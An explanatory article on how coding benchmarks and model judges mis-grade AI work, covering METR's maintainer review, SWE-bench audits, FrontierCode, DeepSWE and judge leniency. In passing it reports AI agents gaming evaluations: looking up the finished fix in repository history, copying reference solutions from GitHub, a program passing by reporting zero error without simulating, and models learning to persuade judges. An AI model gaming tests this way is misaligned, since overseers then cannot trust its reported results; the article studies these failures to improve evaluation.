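Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so m is about 23% and p about 58%. Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjusted score is still too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which gives an adjusted gap of about 16 points at the low end and 29 at the high end. METR acknowledges that its error bars leave out this uncertainty.

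A second measure suggests that minor details explain only part of the gap. METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing, so a strict reviewer and a demanding project would look the same in these data.

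### Whether the gap is growing

METR found weak evidence that test scores rose faster than maintainer scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year after adjustment. If that continued, benchmarks would overstate progress as well as current capability. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. For only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink over time.

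Five models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5 strongly influences this one. It produced 61 patches that passed the tests, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

### Why the maintainers rejected passing patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason: core functionality, damage to other code, code quality, and a small group with no recorded reason. It gives the shares in a chart and describes the changes between models in words:

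- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed, but maintainers also found core functional faults in more of the passing ones.
- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share that maintainers accepted hardly moved. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality.
- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

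A model can therefore make functional progress while its merge rate stays flat, as Opus 4 did.

METR still attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional faults, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. If between 11% (Wang and colleagues) and 20% (*SWE-ABS*) of passing patches were wrong, then at METR's average pass rate of 58%, functional faults would account for 6 to 12 of the 34.9 points in the raw gap. Most of the rest would come from code quality and the reviewers' general strictness, which also led them to reject a third of the human patches. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the studies used different models and projects.

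Reviewers who judge only whether the code works reject far fewer patches. For *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, an expert checked 100 patches that passed the tests and judged eight incomplete.

### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also turned both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, using the estimates of human working time that come with SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
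|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR describes the difference as a roughly sevenfold overstatement. For GPT-5 it is closer to twentyfold. (One chart labels the average difference as 27.5 hours, but the rows above show that it must be minutes.)

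These horizon estimates are less reliable than the gap in scores. SWE-bench gives task times only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the geometric mean of each range. The tasks are also so similar in length that METR had to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but it draws no conclusion about how fast either horizon is growing.

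METR also doesn't mention adjusting for the human baseline here. If it fitted the curve to the raw decisions, some of the drop reflects how often reviewers reject patches in general, since they also rejected a third of the human ones. A fair comparison would then use a figure somewhat above 8 minutes.

Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, played down such gaps, The Decoder reports. He argued that even a tenfold difference closes quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, closing the gap between 8 and 50 minutes would take 8 to 16 months. This assumes that the horizon measured by maintainers' standards grows as fast as the one measured by tests, and METR's data are too noisy to confirm that.

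### What METR does not claim

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a pull request after the first review. METR does not say that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. If so, part of the gap is under-elicitation, meaning the set-up did not bring out all that the models could do.

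The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every pull request. The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognised the human patch that had closed one, or identified the AI patches by patterns typical of AI-written code. Either would weaken the blinding. METR checked whether seeing the same issue several times made reviewers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

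Both METR studies relate their results to an earlier trial in which experienced open-source developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools, even though those tools did well on benchmarks at the time. If code that passes the tests still needs half an hour of repair, that would help explain how both results could be true. The trial used tools from early 2025, and the follow-up has not produced a reliable new estimate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that too many developers now refuse to take part if it means working without AI.

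The newest model in METR's maintainer review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind the current ones. For newer models, the most direct evidence comes from benchmarks that include mergeability in their grading.

### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

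The maintainers divided the criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. An attempt that misses any blocker scores zero. An attempt that clears them all scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check behaviour. When a valid solution uses different names or wording, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.
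- The project's own build and style checks run on the patch.
- The model's own tests run on the old, broken code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch patches that wander beyond the task.
- A language model reads the patch and judges its quality against written instructions.

In one C++ task, the model had to create a helper called LOG_WARNING and send every warning message through it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, but the message could be split in two if the helper is later changed to write somewhere else. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

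Scores were low at first, with Claude Opus 4.8 leading at 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A model's score can be lower than its pass rate because passing attempts don't always earn full credit. If half of a model's attempts cleared every blocker and met 80% of the weighted criteria, its pass rate would be 50% but its score only 40%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the revised version, charts the score but omits the pass rate, so readers who compare the score with a SWE-bench pass rate will overestimate the gap between the two benchmarks. The revised version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet.

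Newer models score higher on version 1.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% by October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers, and the two models scored 45.5% and 42.8% on it. Other models' scores dropped much more. Kimi K3's, for example, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

Some of the new criteria, which Cognition groups under "thoroughness", concern whether the code works. They cover behaviour that a careful developer would infer from the code without being told. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should fix both. A low FrontierCode score can therefore come from code that doesn't fully work as well as from working code that a maintainer would reject, and the published totals don't separate the two.

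Cognition also found fault with merged human code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because audits had revealed subtle edge cases. That fits METR's finding that maintainers would send back a third of the human patches.

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. They define false positives as wrong solutions that pass, so the claim isn't about stricter taste. But elsewhere the article applies the 81% figure to all misclassifications and compares FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". The article doesn't give the underlying rates, and Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders would struggle to check either version.

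*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) scores code quality separately from function. It instructs a model judge to leave functional requirements out of its scores and rate only clarity, design and fit with the project. A zero on any of the three means a problem serious enough to block a merge. With separate results, readers can see whether a model lacks function or quality.

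### Merge rates in ordinary projects

Most AI-written pull requests that real projects merge have no independent reviewer, so special reviews are still needed. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a sample of 2,019, 95% were merged by the same developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median pull request was open for less than half an hour. A merge rate above 90% under these conditions doesn't contradict METR's findings.

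Rejections in real projects are also hard to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from five coding agents. Many of the unmerged ones had failing tests or incomplete fixes, but others had workflow or timing problems that had little to do with the code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers mostly gave no reason when they closed or flagged pull requests they considered AI slop. The reasons they did give ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR hid the source of each patch to avoid rejections of that last kind.

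Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee that the code works, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same popular projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, though some of that difference may reflect the kinds of tasks people give agents.

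## Correct work that graders reject, and the price of stricter tests

Test suites also fail correct patches, so a count of wrong passes alone can't show whether a benchmark overstates or understates a model's ability. The usual remedy for wrong passes is to add tests, but each added test is another that a correct patch can fail.

### Why correct patches fail

A pull request's tests confirm the fix that one developer wrote. They can fail a different but correct fix for several reasons:

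- The tests use a name that the prompt never gave.
- The tests cover features from other issues. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues with nthroot_mod, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero. According to OpenAI, models often made the described fix and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The expected values are themselves wrong. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly worked exactly like "is one of". The developers fixed this later, but the benchmark uses the older tests, which fail a model that implements the operator correctly.
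- The grading set-up is faulty. One Pro test skips itself because the container lacks a component it needs, and the grader scores the skipped test as a failure, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report.

A task from the code checker pylint shows how a missing name can lead graders to reject correct work. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see "a : String" in the diagram. The developer who fixed this put part of the code in a new function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue.

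The developer's test file imports a function called get_annotation near the top. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file. SWE-bench counts a missing test as a failure, so the attempt scores zero even if the diagram is exactly what the user wanted.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave the pylint and SymPy tasks as examples in the audit it published in February 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

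The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked features that the description left out, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks (59.4% of those audited) would make up 16.4% of Verified, so that is the minimum the audit supports. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to treating the audit as an estimate for all 500 tasks in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

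The selection also makes the audit useless for measuring wrong passes. If a task's tests are so weak that they accept almost any patch, the model passes in all 64 runs and the task never enters the sample that engineers review.

A model that has memorized a leaked reference patch can supply the names that unfair tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Two equally able models can therefore score differently on such tasks because one saw more of the answers in training.

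### Unfair tests across the whole benchmark

To estimate how common such tests are in all 500 tasks, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gave two language models the issue and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as unfair only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

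It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. The top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

Flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. They had a language model loosen test requirements that the issue did not specify, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests.

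Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also pass more incorrect patches. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so they should still have failed.

If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, the top 30 submissions would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the leading agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points, which would mean that wrong passes raise scores on Verified more than wrong failures lower them. But Yao and colleagues' audit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 6.1 points, and if that figure is closer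 to correct, the reverse could be true. The evidence doesn't settle whether scores on Verified are too high or too low overall.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro that disagree

OpenAI examined Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents with access to the code then studied each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 flagged tasks, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro based on an estimate of about 30%, which is between these two figures.

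Weak tests account for only 4.1 points of the agent process's 27.4% and 9.4 points of the engineers' 34.1%. Most of the other faults, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omit requirements, cause correct work to fail.

An independent reviewer who had audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks in February came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The most common fault was leniency, with many tests barely checking the requested feature. One task from the forum software NodeBB required letting people register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supplied an email address. The developers had only adjusted old tests to fit a changed function, which was enough for the task to enter the benchmark.

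Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. OpenAI's filter relied on records of failed attempts, and the 445 tasks it didn't flag received no closer review. When a task's tests are so weak that every model passes, the filter has no failures to flag, but a random sample is as likely to include that task as any other.

The two audits also counted faults differently. OpenAI sorted tasks by their main fault, so a task with both an unstated name and an untested feature might be counted only under "strict tests". The independent reviewer compared the tests with Pro's long lists of requirements, which often describe details of the reference patch that no test checks. Many of those details don't matter to users, and the reviewer objected to the lists as well as the tests. The reviewer also relied on Claude to analyze individual tasks, whereas five engineers checked each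 task that OpenAI flagged.

Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, which maintains Pro, later reviewed the full set. They classed 34 tasks (4.7%) as having insufficient tests, close to OpenAI's lower figure. Another 141 had tests that depended on something the instructions never stated. They too listed each task under only one fault.

Counts of faulty tasks are a poor guide to how often models pass wrongly. Yao and colleagues found that 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing attempts on Pro were wrong, far more than the 5% to 10% of tasks with weak tests would suggest. A test suite can look adequate to an engineer but miss the particular mistake a model makes. The independent audit was therefore probably right that leniency is widespread, and OpenAI was right that many tests are unfair. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that outsiders can't easily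 compare the two audits task by task because OpenAI did not publish its labels.

### Datacurve's comparison of Pro and DeepSWE

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, measured both errors on the same attempts in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A model judge supplied the reference verdicts.

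| | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Net effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | about 15 points too low |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | about 1 point too low |

The last column assumes that the percentages are shares of all attempts. VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%, which supports this reading. If the two figures were shares of the wrong and the correct patches respectively, the overall rate would be their weighted average and could not exceed 24%. As shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%, close to the reported 32%.

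The difference matters when calculating the false-positive rate. Suppose Pro's tests passed half of the attempts. Out of every 100 attempts, the tests would wrongly pass 8.5 and correctly reject 26, so 34.5 would be incorrect. The false-positive rate would be 8.5 out of 34.5, or about 25%, which is about three times the published figure.

In one case, the original developer had moved some code into a private helper function. An agent solved the same task by writing the logic directly where it was needed, but its correct solution failed because the tests tried to import the helper.

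Some of the Pro passes were exploit passes. The benchmark's containers held the project's full version history, including the finished fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts, and these attempts accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. The code in such cases does work, but the pass is little evidence that the model could have written it. It is unclear whether Datacurve's 8.5% includes these attempts.

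Datacurve has a commercial interest in showing that its benchmark is more accurate than Pro, and its judge was a language model whose verdicts could also be wrong. However, Datacurve published its tasks, the agents' full records and the evaluation software, so others can check the results.

DeepSWE's graders are hand-written to check observable behavior rather than a particular implementation, according to Epoch AI. This design should reduce wrong failures. Datacurve's low figure for wrong passes on DeepSWE, 0.3 points, is harder to believe, because Yao and colleagues' audit lowered the pass rate by 19.9 points. The two estimates are much closer on Pro, where the audit lowered the pass rate by 15.0 points and Datacurve found 8.5 points of wrong passes.

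The studies covered different models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold. DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code across seven files, and a judge reading a patch that size can easily miss a fault. Yao and colleagues demonstrated each fault with a test that the patch failed and the reference solution passed. Datacurve's 0.3% therefore looks far too low, although DeepSWE's prompts are less than half as long as Pro's, which leaves more room to dispute what a correct solution must do.

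In *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, Kim (2026) ran each of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its task's grader. All of them failed at first because Kim's set-up lacked a component. With that fixed, four still failed, even when rerun separately. Kim could not say whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave random results, or some outside software had changed. In June Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which corrected for changes in outside software and removed unreliable tests. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

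### What happens when tests are added

Adding tests can reduce the number of incorrect attempts that pass, but it can also increase the number of correct attempts that fail. An attempt must pass every test, so added tests can reject attempts that used to pass but cannot make a failing attempt pass. Wu and colleagues note that this holds when the attempts stay fixed and the tests give the same result every time.

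*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects of stricter tests on programming-contest problems, using human solutions already labeled correct or incorrect. A language model wrote programs that generated new test inputs, and solutions known to be correct supplied the expected outputs. On the 257 sampled problems that received new tests, the average false-positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the average share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

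The false-positive rate did not rise on any problem. On two problems, slightly more correct solutions passed than before, because solutions near the time limit can pass in one run and fail in the next.

Whether such a trade reduces the total number of errors depends on how many attempts are correct to begin with. The table applies the average rates to 100 attempts:

| Correct attempts | Errors before | Wrong passes after | Wrong failures after | Errors after |
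|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

At these rates, the added tests reduce the total number of grading errors only if fewer than about 38% of the attempts are correct. A strong model produces few incorrect attempts for the tests to catch and many correct ones that they could reject by mistake. As models improve, stricter tests therefore reject more correct work, unless the tests improve too.

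However, the table probably overstates how often the new tests reject correct solutions. The 99.99% starting figure is high by design, because Chambon and colleagues kept only correct solutions that passed the original tests. Some of the solutions that failed the new tests also had bugs. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had passed before and rejected three solutions labeled correct, all three of which were faulty. But on another, the new inputs were so large that most of the correct solutions ran out of time, and only 12% passed.

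The rates also apply to the new tests before any cleaning. Chambon and colleagues later removed tests that too many correct solutions failed, and dropped problems where the disagreement remained large. However, removing tests can let wrong solutions pass again.

An older study that Wu and colleagues review shows that stricter tests can reject little correct work. Researchers ran generated tests on 638 patches for bugs in Java programs. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches labeled wrong and rejected 16 of the 257 labeled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those 16 were wrong, so the tests had rejected only six of 247 correct patches, or 2.4%.

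### Why new graders seem to err on the strict side

Graders written from scratch also appear to reject correct work more often than they accept wrong work. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built 23 tasks in which agents revive old software or recreate industrial programs from a specification. They found 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work.

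Some graders required more accuracy than the prescribed method could deliver. Liu and colleagues solved each case exactly as specified, measured the error, and found that four tolerances were too tight. Another grader used a foreign-currency scaling factor that the specification never defined. The team checked this grader after three models produced identical figures that differed from the expected ones.

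Agreement among models doesn't prove that the grader is wrong. In one case, four solutions gave the same area for a shape, but the reference value was correct. The software that generated the task had repaired the shape's self-crossing outline before measuring it, while the grading software had not.

One of the two wrong passes came from a rule that accepted a solution if it passed 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, a program could fail one and still get full marks, even when that failure proved its circuit wrong. The other involved a fluid flow simulator. A 134-line program could pass without simulating anything, by copying formulas from the specification and reporting an error of zero, because the grader accepted the reported number without recalculating it.

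The ratio of 24 to two doesn't mean that wrong passes are rare. In all but one of the 28 cases, the team had at first attributed the discrepancy to the model. Investigators usually start from a surprising failure, so they are less likely to examine a wrong pass, which looks like a success. The same bias affected OpenAI's selection of tasks in February. The figures also count defects in graders rather than affected attempts, and one defect can affect many attempts or none.

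Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Veritas*, where coding agents wrote the graders after seeing each task but no solution. These graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work, though the test material may have favored that result. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues tested the graders on the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. An empty patch is much easier to reject than a plausible mistake by a strong model, so this test could reveal little about how lenient the graders were.

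### Repairing unfair tasks without adding tests

Evaluators can reject fewer correct solutions, without weakening the tests, by telling the model what the tests require. When Dan and colleagues revised Pro in October 2026, they added any behavior that a hidden test checked but the instructions omitted. If an edit responded to a flagged fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit stayed only if that solution passed.

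They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. On the remaining 642, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. In July, the best score on the original version was about 80%. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that faults in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures.

The revision also removed some passes that came from exploits. With internet access, one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed 237 of those tasks after the team blocked the site. Agents now have no internet access during the task, and the grader tests each patch in a fresh container.

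The engineers did less about weak tests. They discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and strengthened the tests in one, but otherwise wrote no new ones. Any incorrect solutions that pass the remaining tests still raise the score, while many of the wrongful rejections that used to offset them are gone. The revised benchmark rejects correct work less often, but its scores may overstate ability in a way that the original scores did not.

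## Model judges that accept wrong answers

Datacurve's comparison of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE relied on a model judge, which appears to have missed most of the wrong passes on DeepSWE. Unlike a test suite, a judge reads the whole answer, so it could in principle detect any fault. But many wrong answers look right, so a judge can miss their mistakes.

### How a verdict becomes a score

When the judge has a reference answer, its prompt includes the criteria for a match and an instruction to return a short verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Question-answering evaluations usually use the prompt OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, *Judging Against the Reference*, 2026). A program then typically calculates the pass rate as the share of all answers judged "correct".

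A judge without a reference answer may instead get background, such as documents that the model being graded had looked up. The program computes the pass rate the same way in either case, so readers can't tell from the rate alone whether the judge had a reference answer.

With a rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each of several criteria, and a program adds up the points or compares the total with a pass mark. A fault lowers the score only if the rubric has a place for it and the program uses the result. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored each conversation on customer intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 such notes, 114 of them about the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category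 for these faults, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

None of the 125 counted as a failure. The pass/fail check ignored the rubric scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check found no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often detected the faults, but the check did not use its findings.

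### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the team added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts graded the 1,200 answers, and then five of the six models graded them too.

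The team measured agreement between judge and experts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them accepts an answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

| Reference in the prompt | κ on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | κ on questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
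|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on questions it could not answer were close to chance until it saw an expert's answer. Working out its own answer first did not help. The judges were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those from other models. The margins of error are wide (0.14 for the figure of 0.16), but the other four judges showed the same pattern.

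*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) measured the same weakness in a frontier judge. The study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. A program had computed the correct answers from records of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on the Qwen3-14B model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded every answer under three conditions.

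| Judge | Material in the prompt | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved documents | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved documents | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |
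| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved documents | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Retrieved documents hardly helped Claude, because eight passages of text can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. On questions that compared two materials or covered a trend over several years, Claude's verdicts without a reference were no better than chance.

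Most of this error doesn't show in the overall scores. Without a reference, Claude put the systems' average accuracy at 23.0%, only 2.6 percentage points too high. But at the rates in the table, Claude would accept about 14 correct answers and 9 wrong ones out of every 100, so about 38% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The score is nearly right because Claude also rejected almost a third of the correct answers.

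Without a reference, both smaller judges inverted the ranking, putting the system that had no access to the literature first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%. One likely reason is that Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, entirely from memory, so a judge with the same or similar training would tend to rate them as plausible.

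Some of these errors may be due to strict scoring. For questions about a record value, an answer counted as correct only if it also cited the right paper, so a judge could accept a correct number and still be marked wrong. This could account for part of the difference between 0.1% and 11.1%, but probably not all of it.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same leniency in three languages. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings. Human judgments on a subset generally supported the changed verdicts.

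### Answers that look authoritative

Model judges accept some wrong answers much more often than others. One of the six systems that Han and colleagues tested could query the device database. Without a reference answer, Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched only text. It estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. A precise statistic from a database looks authoritative, and the answer doesn't show whether the query was right.

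When Claude could also read the query and its output, it caught some of the mistakes, such as a query that computed a mean where the question asked for a median and another that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells made of a tin–lead alloy. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the reference answer.

Judges are also generous when they give scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judge models and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. It attributes this to the judges having nothing to compare each answer with, because most answers seem strong when read alone. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a related risk, that a model trained against such a judge learns to persuade it without becoming more accurate.

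### Mathematical proofs

A judge that compares only final answers can pass a solution that reaches the right number through a false step or a lucky guess. That is a false positive for anyone who reads the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes such solutions as having limited value to mathematicians, so its benchmark adds a separate check on correctness.

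Grading a proof is harder than comparing answers. *RefGrader* (2025) had a language model check each proof step by step, list its errors and grade it from 0 to 7. The model tended to give too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4. Many of these grading errors would not change a pass/fail score, because a proof that deserves 0 points but gets 3 still fails.

Frontier judges have also given high marks to proofs of false statements. In one algebra problem from *QEDBENCH* (2026), some models "proved" a false statement by inventing algebraic facts, such as that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a structure in which every ideal has a single generator. Nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1, while human graders gave them 0. On another flawed problem, a model correctly pointed out the error, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview deducted marks for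 dismissing the premise. The judges apparently assumed that a problem given to a student must be sound.

A model judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with a human grader. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passed a proof only if all three of its judge verdicts were passes. This rule disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed. GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the judges on 10 of the 25 proofs that only the judges had passed and 8 of the 15 that only the human had passed.

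The grading scale explains many of the wrong passes. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to round a largely correct proof with a gap to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. The human grader had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs. These wrong passes are still errors in the pass rate, but a better scale could remove some of them without a better judge.

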